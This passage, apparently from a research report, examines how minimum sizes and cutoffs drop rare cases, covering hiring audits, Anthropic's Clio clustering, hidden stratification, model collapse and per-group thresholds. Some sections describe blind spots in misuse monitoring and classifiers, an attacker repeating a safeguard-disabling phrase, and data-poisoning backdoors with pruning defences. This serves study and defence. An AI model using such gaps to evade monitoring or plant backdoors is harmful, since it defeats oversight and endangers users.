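Missing personal data may hide more than the 2% rule does. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all x unknown applicants belonged to one group. If the tool selected s of the group's n known applicants, the group's true selection rate lies between

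s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

Suppose 100 applicants belong to unknown groups. The true selection rate is between 45% and 55% for a group with 500 selected out of 1,000, but between 5% and 95% for a group with five selected out of ten, which makes the smaller group's audit result almost meaningless. With these bounds, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That is close to a worst case, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they have the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the figure falls to 28%.

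The city does not allow auditors to fill these gaps by guessing an applicant's race or sex. The required categories also leave out disability, age and pregnancy, so a tool could reject most disabled applicants without affecting any figure in the audit.

### How Anthropic groups conversations

Companies that run chatbots face a similar problem when they publish usage data, made harder because conversations are often private. Anthropic's tool Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, reports what people use its model Claude for without showing analysts the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool works.

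Claude first answers a question about each conversation in a sample, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out names and other personal details. Another program turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means algorithm then uses these lists to group the conversations into k clusters. Claude names and describes each cluster and arranges the clusters into broader categories.

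Clio drops any cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The second condition matters because one person can have hundreds of conversations on an unusual subject. A model then checks the descriptions and removes any that contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated check found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, in 1.5% of the summaries and in none of the final cluster descriptions. The test is good evidence for the whole procedure, but it does not show how much the minimum sizes contribute.

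A rare subject may disappear even before Clio applies the minimums. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so a few unusual conversations usually end up in a larger cluster about something similar. Claude names the cluster after reading 50 randomly chosen summaries from it. If five of a cluster's 500 conversations concern a rare kind of misuse, there is a 59% chance that none is among the 50. Even if one is, Claude is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries rather than one or two.

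In Clio's main accuracy test, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 20 broad categories, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right one. The categories averaged almost 1,000 conversations each, so none was rare, and the test does not address the loss of rare cases. On a similar set about harmful subjects, accuracy was 84%. The researchers acknowledge that the grouping can work poorly for rare topics.

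### When a hidden figure becomes a zero

How a company marks hidden figures also affects what readers conclude. Anthropic publishes some results by country and region in its Economic Index, a series of reports on Claude's use at work. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) gives minimums of 200 conversations per country and 100 per region. It uses the label "not_classified" both for data hidden to protect privacy and for conversations that Claude could not classify, so a researcher cannot tell from the label which reason applies.

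A chart in Anthropic's September 2025 report goes further by counting a pattern of use as 0% when privacy rules hid its figure. For each work task, the chart compares how often people used Claude for automation (handing over the work) and augmentation (working on it together), each of which covers several patterns.

Suppose a task has 40 conversations, and the minimum for each pattern is 15 conversations. One automation pattern has 16, and two augmentation patterns have 12 each. Augmentation is more common, with 24 conversations to 16, but the chart would show 40% automation and no augmentation, so the task would count as one where automation dominates.

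Anthropic explains the substitution in the caption, and in a later analysis in the same report it marks the hidden values as missing instead. But it uses the chart for one of the report's headline comparisons, that automation dominates in 97% of tasks among businesses that connect to Claude through their own software and in 47% on Claude.ai. The broad difference is probably real, because 77% of business records showed automation and 12% showed augmentation. The exact figures of 97% and 47% are less certain, especially if they include many rarely used tasks.

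### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

Until 2026, only Anthropic's staff could choose the questions for Clio. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organization METR designed their own studies. Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR from about 250,000 sessions of the programming tool Claude Code. The samples came from April and May 2026 and left out business customers.

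The researchers saw only clusters and totals. Anthropic dropped some small clusters and merged others that were too small to publish separately. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that some published clusters therefore combine distinct activities. It adds that cluster names tend to emphasize the most worrying members, so a merged cluster can make a rare harm look common or hide it.

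Anthropic's staff then read every remaining cluster description. In each study, they edited or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters, which held 3% to 4.3% of the conversations, and told the researchers why. These percentages exclude anything already removed by the minimum sizes.

To test the privacy protections, Anthropic gave the results to specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to identify users. They did not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic didn't consider this a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users "substantially" in future studies.

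A higher minimum would make the results less detailed. Anthropic has not published its minimums for these clusters, but suppose the minimum were 50 users in a sample of 250,000 conversations, each from a different user. The rarest subject that could have its own cluster would occur in one conversation in 5,000. With a minimum of 500, it would occur in one in 500. Because the minimum is a fixed number of users, not a share of the sample, Anthropic could compensate by drawing a sample ten times as large. This would restore rare subjects that many people raise, but not those that only a handful of people ever raise.

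Readers can sometimes work out a small hidden figure from the published ones. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which users' frustration is rated low, medium or high. If the published figures are 70% low and 29% medium, the remaining conversation must be rated high. Anthropic accepts this as long as it reveals nothing about an identifiable person. A publisher could prevent this by also hiding the medium figure, but readers would then lose information about 29 more conversations.

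The same subtraction can help researchers. If the published clusters contain 96% of a sample, researchers know that 4% is missing, but not whether it consists of harmless oddities or something serious.

### Do safety systems fill the gap?

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns". Requiring a minimum number of accounts per cluster makes this worse in published results. If one person holds 1,000 conversations about building a weapon, Clio may group those conversations into their own cluster and then drop the cluster because it has only one user.

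Anthropic therefore runs Clio differently for safety work. It switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorized staff can trace results back to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues used this setup to find a network of accounts producing keywords to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, so checking conversations individually would have missed the network.

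Without minimum sizes, small clusters stay visible, but k-means can still place a few unusual conversations in a large harmless cluster. The number of clusters also limits how many groups can appear separately. Tamkin and colleagues keep this number secret because it could reveal how much coordinated activity someone could carry out without forming a separate cluster.

Anthropic also uses classifiers, which check conversations one at a time and can flag a case even if nothing else resembles it. In principle, they can catch much of what a minimum group size hides, if they recognize the harm. To look for the classifiers' mistakes, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how worrying each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71.

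The disagreements revealed some blind spots in the classifiers, which often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, and 60% in a cluster of requests for extremely sexual and violent novels. They also flagged harmless conversations about CVs and the game Dungeons & Dragons. These results date from 2024, so current classifiers may perform differently.

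This comparison uses cluster averages, so it would not reveal a rare failure. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 conversations, of which five are extremely dangerous and rated 5, and the rest are rated 1. The average is 1.02, almost the same as for a harmless cluster. If the classifiers miss all five, the comparison won't reveal them either. The harms that both systems are most likely to miss are therefore those that are rare and unlike anything the classifiers have learned to detect.

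Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025. Anthropic clearly doesn't depend on published usage reports to find misuse. But the number of bans doesn't show how many violations Anthropic missed, or whether those were unusual.

Outside researchers also cannot use these internal systems to check what the reports leave out. In the pilot, Anthropic shared most clusters about misuse but withheld details of how users had evaded its safeguards. It also passes aggregate results about misuse to its own safety team. So the company may know about a rare harm that is missing from the data outsiders use to judge how serious the risks are.

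### Errors in groups that nobody has labelled

An audit can compare groups only if someone has recorded who or what belongs to each one. Researchers call it hidden stratification when a good average conceals poor results in an unlabelled subgroup.

The term "hidden stratification" comes from medical imaging. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) examined a model trained to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. The model did worse on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis, and the original labels did not distinguish them from treated patients.

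Doctors can look for such groups by reviewing the cases the model got wrong or by listing the subtypes of a disease in advance, but both methods depend on someone thinking of the right distinction. Automated searches instead check many combinations of recorded attributes, such as "over 70, female, portable scanner", and report those with unusually high error rates.

These searches need a minimum group size to avoid false alarms. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 5% in every group, and a program examines 10,000 separate groups of 20 records. About 26 of them will have an observed error rate of 25% or more by chance alone. With 200 records in each group, almost certainly none would.

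The minimum also saves computing time because, as in the search for shopping patterns, the program can skip every subgroup of a group that is too small. *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) uses this shortcut. It also ranks the remaining groups by a score that rewards both high error and large size:

α(group's error rate / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α)(n / size of the group − 1),

where n is the total number of records and α sets how much the error rate counts compared with size.

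Suppose there are 10,000 records with an overall error rate of 5%, and α is 0.95. A group of 500 with an error rate of 15% scores 0.95, while a group of 50 with an error rate of 50% scores −1.4. If the minimum size were 1% of the records, the search would not consider the smaller group. A higher α would raise its score, but would also raise the scores of small groups whose high error rates are due to chance.

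Such a search would have found the chest-drain problem only if the records had included a column for drains. Other methods need no such column because they cluster images or texts by similarity, as Clio does with conversations. They can find a subgroup that nobody has named, but a small subgroup may again be hidden in a larger cluster where the model does well.

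## When does losing rare cases become a safety or security risk?

Losing rare cases becomes a safety risk when the model then fails in a way that does serious harm and nobody notices in time, and a security risk when someone can cause the failure on purpose. A pipeline can also lose many rare cases without hurting anyone. For example, if a tokenizer splits an unusual word into three pieces, the user pays for two more tokens.

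### Expected harm

Accuracy gives every error the same weight. Expected harm weights each error by the damage it does:

H = N × (f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + …),

where N is the number of uses, fᵢ is the share of uses that end in a failure of kind i, and sᵢ is the average harm such a failure does. The table uses invented figures for an assistant with 10 million uses a day.

| Failure | Frequency | Cases a day | Harm per case | Harm a day |
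|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad formatting | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | $0.10 | $10,000 |
| Wrong drug dose | 1 in a million | 10 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Deleted company database | 1 in a billion | 0.01 | $10 million | $100,000 |

The two rare failures make up about one error in 10,000 but do 15 times as much harm as the formatting errors. Eliminating both would raise accuracy by only 0.0001 percentage points. A failure that is k times rarer than another does more total harm if each occurrence is more than k times as harmful. Wrong doses are 10,000 times rarer than bad formatting, so they do more total harm if each one costs over $1,000.

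The harm a cutoff does depends on how much it raises fᵢ. If pruning doubles the rate of wrong doses, it adds $50,000 a day in harm, which the developer can compare with the savings. Pruning a part that had nothing to do with doses adds none of this harm.

This calculation works poorly for very rare failures because nobody knows how often they happen. After 100,000 tests without a deleted database, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 3 in 100,000. At $10 million per case, the expected harm could be as high as $300 per use, and that bound is too loose to be useful. The developer may do better to reduce the severity, for example by keeping backups or requiring a person to approve deletions, since both help even if the frequency is unknown.

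### Four conditions

The safety or security risk from losing rare cases is higher when a failure does severe harm, people use the model very often, several stages cut the same group, or the tests and monitoring have the same gaps as the training data.

The harm a failure does depends on its severity and the volume of use, and more of one can make up for less of the other. With 10,000 uses a day instead of 10 million, the assistant would delete a database about once in 270 years instead of once in 100 days. But high volume gives developers more chances to notice a problem. They will miss ten wrong doses a day only if users cannot tell that the doses are wrong or have no way to report them.

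Cuts at several stages make the model more likely to handle a group badly, but a cut at one stage can be enough. If a developer deletes the only expert that handles a rare language, careful work at the other stages will not restore the model's ability in that language.

The last condition keeps the developer from noticing the loss. If an independent test includes the missing cases, the developer can see the failure and correct it before release, however severe it would have been.

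### Losses at several stages

Suppose a rare group makes up 1% of a million records, and three stages in a row each keep 90% of the common records and 50% of the rare ones.

| | Rare records | Common records | Rare share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1.00% |
| After one stage | 5,000 | 891,000 | 0.56% |
| After two stages | 2,500 | 801,900 | 0.31% |
| After three stages | 1,250 | 721,710 | 0.17% |

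This example is hypothetical and assumes that the stages act independently. If all three reject the same records, such as pages with the same dialect spellings, the group's share stops falling at 0.56%. If the second stage rejects all the rare records that the first one kept, none are left.

Early losses can also push a group below a later cutoff. A group that started at 3% would end at 0.5%, below the 2% minimum in New York's hiring audits.

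Checking each stage separately can miss the total effect. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower et al., 2017) showed that a series of decisions may be unfair even if each one is fair by itself. For example, a group with an impact ratio of 0.8 at each of three hiring stages would just pass the four-fifths rule every time, but its overall ratio would be 0.8³, or about 0.51.

No study seems to have followed one group from the tokenizer to the published results and measured the total loss. *Fair Preprocessing* (2021) examined individual steps of data preparation and found that filtering records and deleting rows with missing values introduced bias. It notes that minority groups' records often have more missing values. *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* (2024) found that compression does not always harm small groups, but it did not test combinations of compression methods.

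The closest measurement comes from speech recognition. In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested how compression changes existing accuracy gaps between groups of speakers in Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech-recognition models. They removed half the weights of the largest model with a pruning method called Wanda. On a test of spoken commands, the word error rate rose by 7.9 percentage points for Black speakers but by only 0.4 points for Asian speakers, for whom the model already worked best. Assuming each error takes five seconds to correct, the gap between the two groups more than doubled, from 30 to 64 seconds of corrections per minute of speech.

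Pruning thus added to an existing disadvantage, but rarity may not be the reason. Native American, Pacific Islander and Middle Eastern speakers are probably rarer in the training data than Black speakers, yet their error rates rose by less than 1.5 points.

Other kinds of compression had different effects. Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, narrowed the gaps in 21 of 27 comparisons. Storing the smallest model's weights in 4 bits seriously harmed transcription of some West African accents. With one 4-bit method, the number of Kanuri-accented recordings whose transcripts had long repetitions or were far too long rose from 3 to 20 out of 66 (4.5% to 30%). The sample is small, so the exact rate is uncertain. In the largest model, the same method did not significantly increase this problem for any accent.

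### Tests that share the gaps

Ginjala and colleagues point out that auditors usually test the full model, although people often use a compressed one. An audit of the full Whisper model would have found the gap between Black and Asian speakers, but pruning more than doubled that gap. Auditing full models would still have helped in choosing between them, because 4-bit and 8-bit compression hardly changed which models had the widest gaps.

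Other tests leave out the group altogether. COMPAS is a system that US courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and researchers often test fairness methods on a dataset of its scores from Florida. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) examined how published studies had prepared this dataset. Most often, the studies kept only two racial groups and deleted or merged the others. None kept Asian or Native American people as separate groups, so none could show whether a method worked for them.

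Adding a second safeguard helps much less if it has the same gaps as the first. Suppose a safety test and a monitoring system each miss 10% of failure types. About 1% of types get past both if the gaps are unrelated, but 10% do if the gaps coincide, which can happen when developers build both safeguards from the same filtered data.

### When an attacker chooses the input

An estimate of expected harm weights each case by its natural frequency, but an attacker can choose which cases occur. Suppose a phrase that switches off a model's safeguards occurs by chance once in a trillion requests. At a billion requests a day, ordinary users would type it about once every three years. An attacker who knows the phrase can use it a thousand times in an afternoon. The harm then depends on how often the attacker tries, how often the phrase works and how much damage each success does, rather than on the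 phrase's natural frequency.

Attackers can also search for weak spots they don't know about. If one input in a million causes a failure, a program that tries three million random inputs has a 95% chance of finding one. Rare inputs, including under-trained tokens, are an obvious place to look because developers have probably tested them least.

An attacker can also plant a rare case in the training data, which is called data poisoning. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to attack because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on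 data that included a small number of documents meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger. In this case, the trigger made the model write gibberish.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a small dataset). The number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

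A minimum count would offer little protection. A trigger in 250 documents would pass even the minimum of 200 that Google used for its word counts from a trillion words of web text. A minimum high enough to exclude the trigger would also exclude every legitimate phrase that is just as rare. The experiment is evidence that a model can learn from extremely rare examples, at least if they all teach the same simple pattern.

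Writing gibberish is easy to learn, and more complex backdoors may need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Today's leading models are also much larger than those in the study.

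### Can pruning remove a backdoor?

A backdoor is a rare behaviour that developers want to lose, so a cutoff may help here. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) tested this on three networks with backdoors, one of which misread traffic signs that had a sticky note on them. The researchers ran ordinary inputs through each network and removed the least active neurons from one of its later layers, stopping when accuracy had fallen by about 4%. Many of the neurons that responded to the backdoor trigger were dormant on ordinary inputs, so pruning removed them.

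Pruning failed against an attacker who expected it and trained the backdoor into neurons that ordinary inputs also use. In the network that recognized spoken digits, lowering the backdoor's success rate to 13% now reduced accuracy by 55%. Liu and colleagues therefore added a short period of retraining on clean data after the pruning, which worked much better. The table shows how often the backdoors succeeded.

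| Network | No defence | Pruning | Pruning and retraining | Pruning and retraining, attacker expects pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 2% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 29% | 37% |

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary inputs, so their results do not show whether pruning also harmed rare but legitimate abilities. A neuron that responds only to an unusual road sign can be as inactive on those inputs as one that responds only to a sticky note.

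Backdoors that come from very few poisoned examples are harder to prune away. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023) reports that when 0.05% of the training images contained the trigger, an older pruning method lowered accuracy on clean images to 14%. The paper's own method lowered it to 56%, and retraining then raised it to 77%. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) suggests a reason. When 10% of the training images were poisoned, the network represented them separately from clean images, but at 1% the two representations overlapped.

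Results for language models are mixed. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) tested six ways of pruning BERT. The best reduced the success rate of one backdoor from 42% to 32%, but retraining at a higher learning rate without pruning reduced it to 33%.

*BackdoorLLM* (2024) tested pruning on Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. For backdoors that make the model refuse requests, the average success rate fell from 84% to 27%. For backdoors that make it answer harmful requests, the paper reports a fall from 96% to 86%, but the 96% matches its figures for a different task, and elsewhere it gives 84% for harmful requests. If 84% is the right starting point, pruning didn't lower the success rate. Pruning also raised the model's perplexity on both tasks, from about 7.5 to more than 11.

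*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a more precise method. It searches for a phrase that works like the trigger, compares the model's activity with and without that phrase, and weakens only the neurons that react strongly, about 0.1% of the total. In six models, this cut the success of backdoors by more than 95% and preserved an average of 97% of normal performance. The method chooses neurons by how they respond to the phrase instead of how seldom they are active, so it should be less likely to remove other rare abilities. But it works only if the search finds a suitable phrase. In the two models that Li and colleagues examined most closely, fragments of a trigger often worked too, which makes the search easier.

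### Why rare groups can matter for average accuracy

Even a developer who cares only about average accuracy may have reason to keep rare cases. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why models often do best when they memorize unusual examples. He measures how far a model has memorized an example's label by

P(correct after training with the example) − P(correct after training without it).

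A high value means that the model could not have worked out the label from the rest of the data.

Suppose 2,000 kinds of image each make up one in 10,000 of all images, or 20% in total. In a training set of 10,000 images, each kind has a 37% chance of occurring exactly once. If a developer deletes every image that is the only one of its kind because it might be noise, about 736 of these kinds disappear from the training set. They make up 7.4% of the images the model will receive in use, and it may get most of those wrong.

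A learning program cannot determine from a single example whether it belongs to one of these 2,000 kinds or to something so rare that it will hardly ever occur again. Memorizing a useless example does little harm, but ignoring a useful one can make the program fail on the whole kind, so the most accurate strategy is to memorize both.

Feldman calculated how much accuracy a model loses when it does not learn rare cases. The calculation assumes 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common subgroup is one-tenth as common as the first. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subgroup, and a model that does not learn these examples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. The best possible model would have an error rate of about 15%.

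Some evidence comes from differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single example can affect the model, which prevents it from memorizing individual labels. Feldman cites a case in which this method lowered accuracy on an image test from 92.8% to 82.7%. Private training also adds random noise, which may account for part of the drop.

The theory holds only if subgroups with about one example each make up a large share of the data. If all the rare cases make up only 2% of the data, losing them cannot lower accuracy by more than two percentage points. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets. It also says that memorizing can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong.

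### Repeated loss when models train on generated text

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, which can remove more rare cases with every generation. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) drew wide attention to this problem, known as model collapse.

A simple calculation shows how sampling alone can cause it. Suppose the first model trains on a sample of real text, and each later model trains on a sample of the same size written by the one before. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, rare kinds of case vanish by chance:

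| Generation | Chance that a kind expected twice has vanished | Chance that a kind expected 20 times has vanished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | practically zero |
| 2 | 28% | practically zero |
| 5 | 54% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 71% | 3% |

A kind of case that drops to zero can never return, because no later model is trained on an example of it. Real models may lose rare cases faster, since they tend to favour common patterns.

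The outcome changes if developers keep the real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared replacing earlier data with adding to it, both in theory and in experiments. Models tended to collapse when generated data replaced the earlier data each time, but when generated data were added to the original data, the test error stayed below a fixed limit no matter how many generations followed. In the example above, keeping the first sample would preserve every kind it contained, but would not recover the 14% of kinds expected to appear twice that never entered it.

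Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of model collapse in the research. They argue that developers can easily avoid the most catastrophic forms, because nobody is likely to discard all real data after each generation. But they consider the loss of rare cases a real threat, and note that it can happen while the average error stays the same.

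Later studies confirm the value of mixing original and generated text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that adding original web text gave better results than using generated text alone, with every generation method it tested. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that the right mixture can speed up training considerably, even though the generated text had a narrower range of word sequences. Mixtures with textbook-style generated text did worse on some kinds of text, especially when there was little training data.

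These averages may hide slower progress on rare knowledge. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) describes three phases of training on mixed data. The model first learns common knowledge quickly, then stalls because the generated text contains little rare knowledge, and improves again only after it has seen enough real text. A developer who tests a mixture in a short training run might therefore stop too early to notice the missing rare knowledge.

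## Which stratified methods have been shown to protect rare cases?

Developers can reduce the loss of rare cases by dividing the data into groups, or strata, and giving each one its own threshold, quota or sample. The best evidence that this protects rare or difficult groups comes from image and short-text classifiers. Keeping equal numbers of training examples from each known group, or more from groups with high error rates, usually made these models more accurate on the groups they handled worst. Other stratified methods save analysts' time, raise average scores or reduce the number of human ratings an evaluation needs, but researchers have rarely measured their effect on rare groups.

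### A separate minimum for each item

One of these methods comes from the research on shopping baskets. Analysts who use the item-specific minimum supports that Liu and colleagues proposed can set them by hand or use the formula

MIS(i) = max(β × f(i), LS),

where MIS(i) is the minimum for item i, f(i) is the share of transactions that contain it, β is a number between 0 and 1, and LS is the lowest minimum allowed. With β at 0.5 and LS at 0.1%, this gives:

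| Item | Share of transactions | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | 40% | 20% |
| Food processor | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| Pasta machine | 0.12% | 0.1% |
| Truffle slicer | 0.05% | 0.1% |

The truffle slicer still fails, because LS remains an ordinary cutoff for the rarest items.

A combination of items must reach the lowest minimum support set for any item in it. If bread and milk were each in 40% of baskets and people bought them independently, 16% of baskets would contain both. The program would drop the pair because its minimum is 20%. A food processor and a cooking pan need to appear together in only 0.15% of baskets.

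When items have separate minimums, the program can no longer speed up the search by skipping every larger set that contains a failed one. For example, bread and milk may fail at 16%, while bread, milk and a food processor pass at 0.15%. Liu and colleagues solved this by sorting the items from lowest minimum to highest and building each set in that order. The first item then determines the minimum for the whole set. Adding later items can only lower the support, so the program can stop extending a set once it fails.

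They tested the method on artificial data with 1,000 items and 100,000 transactions. With β at 0.25 and LS at 0.2%, it returned less than 61% as many combinations as a single minimum of 0.2%. On a customer's data, where some items were in 500 of the 700 transactions and others in 30, it returned 8.5% as many as a single minimum of 1%, and the customer was happy with the shorter list.

The experiments counted the combinations that the method removed, but not how many of those were useless. The method cannot find anything that a single minimum of LS would miss, but it lets analysts set LS low enough for rare items and still have a list short enough to read.

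Some meaningless rules still pass. Suppose a rare item is in a share f of baskets, a common item is in a share g, and people buy them independently. Both items then appear together in f × g of baskets. If the pair's cutoff is β × f rather than the stricter LS, the pair passes by chance whenever g is above β. With β at 0.25, any item in more than a quarter of baskets can form such pairs with rare items.

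### A separate filter threshold for each language

Filters for training text raise a similar problem, because a threshold that suits English may remove ordinary text in another language. For example, some filters reject pages with an unusually high or low average word length, but Chinese words have fewer characters than English ones and German words have more.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, looked for a way to set thresholds automatically for more than 1,000 languages. They compared five rules:

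- English: use the English threshold unchanged.
- Standard deviations: place the threshold as many standard deviations from the language's mean as the English threshold is from the English mean.
- Equal share: remove the same share of text as the English threshold removes in English.
- Ten percent: remove exactly the most extreme 10% of a reference text.
- Median ratio: multiply the English threshold by the ratio of the two languages' medians.

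Suppose English pages have an average word length of 5 letters, with a standard deviation of 1, and the filter rejects pages with an average above 8. In another language, the average is 8 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the English threshold would remove about half of that language's pages. The standard-deviation rule, which keeps the threshold three standard deviations above the mean, gives 12.5. Multiplying the English threshold by the ratio of the two medians gives 12.8 if each median equals the mean.

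Penedo and colleagues compared the rules by training 207 models of about 1.5 billion parameters, each on one of nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai or Turkish. They calculated most of the rules twice, once from Wikipedia and once from Common Crawl. They then ranked the models in each language by benchmark score, with lower ranks being better, and averaged the ranks.

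| What the filter measures | No filter | English thresholds | Best rule | Its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line endings and line length | 7.00 | – | Ten percent, from Wikipedia | 3.00 |
| Word length and non-alphabetic words | 6.33 | – | Equal share, from Wikipedia | 3.22 |
| Repetition | 6.22 | 4.22 | Standard deviations, from Common Crawl | 2.22 |

The English thresholds are missing from two rows because the researchers excluded any rule under which a single filter would have removed more than 75% of some language's text, or nothing at all. This is good evidence that English thresholds can fail badly for other languages. But only the repetition filters allow a direct comparison, and average ranks do not show how large the difference was.

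The gain over no filtering is clearer. In longer training runs, the full set of filters raised the average score in all six languages for which the paper gives detailed results, with gains from 0.9 points for Thai to 3.9 for French. The six do not include Swahili or Telugu, the two test languages with the fewest resources.

Swahili results are available for a different threshold, the minimum confidence a language identifier must have before the pipeline accepts a page. Penedo and colleagues set this threshold separately for each language, at one standard deviation below that language's median confidence, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. The threshold was 0.9 for Russian and 0.3 for Swahili. Even the low Swahili threshold removed 64% of the pages labelled as Swahili, and the model's score rose from 8.8 to 10.9. A threshold of 0.544 removed 70% and raised the score to 11.6.

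Removing most of a rare language's text helped, presumably because many of the pages were junk or in another language. The share of a group's text that a filter removes is a poor measure of harm when the group's labels are unreliable.

### Quotas for training examples

Data selection saves computing time by training on part of a dataset. Many methods score each example by how difficult it is for a preliminary model, then keep the hardest ones. In *DROP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) examined how several of these methods affect different classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes of equal size. The method with arguably the best average accuracy removed whole classes when it kept 10% of the pictures.

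In 2022, Zheng and colleagues proposed coverage-based selection to keep a wider range of examples. It sorts the examples by difficulty, divides them into bins and draws a random sample from each, so the selected set doesn't consist only of the hardest examples. Although the method works without group labels, it doesn't reserve places for any particular group.

*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang et al., 2025) tested the method with 50 bins on ten datasets that contain misleading patterns. In one, Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land. A model that classifies by background can therefore do well on average, but it will fail on the rare pictures of waterbirds on land.

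The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over the ten datasets, for models trained on 40% of the examples. Difficulty here is the distance between the preliminary model's predicted probabilities and the correct label.

| Which examples the developer keeps | Average worst-group accuracy | Better than random | Worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.8% | – | – |
| Hardest | 56.1% | 6 datasets | 3 datasets |
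| Random within difficulty bins | 53.5% | 4 datasets | 4 datasets |
| Equal numbers from each group, as far as possible | 66.3% | 7 datasets | 3 datasets |

Dividing the data by difficulty did not consistently protect rare cases. It did no better on average with a score based on an example's distance from the centre of its cluster. Dividing the data by the actual groups helped much more, but a developer can only do this if they know the groups.

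DRoP, short for distributionally robust pruning, is the method that Vysogorets and colleagues developed to protect difficult classes. A preliminary model first measures the error rate eₖ of each class k on held-out examples. If the developer wants to keep a share d of the whole dataset, the share to keep from class k is

dₖ = d × eₖ / ē,

where ē is the average error rate over all examples. If the formula asks for more examples than a class has, DRoP keeps the whole class and divides the remaining places among the others in proportion to their quotas. The following example has three classes of 1,000 pictures each.

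| Class | Error rate | Pictures kept at d = 30% | Pictures kept at d = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | 5% | 69 | 160 |
| Cats | 20% | 277 | 640 |
| Otters | 40% | 554 | 1,000 |

DRoP picks the pictures within each class at random. Vysogorets and colleagues explain both choices with a simple model. Two equally common classes lie on a line, centred at −1 and 1, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. The classifier assigns everything to the left of a dividing point to the first class. When the point is set to minimise the average error, the classifier gets 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one wrong. Moving the point to −1/3 gives both classes an error rate of 9.1%, and raises the average error only from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

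Training normally minimizes the average error, but changing the mix of examples can make it choose the fairer point. The best dividing point is where the two bell curves cross, with each curve's height scaled by the number of training examples:

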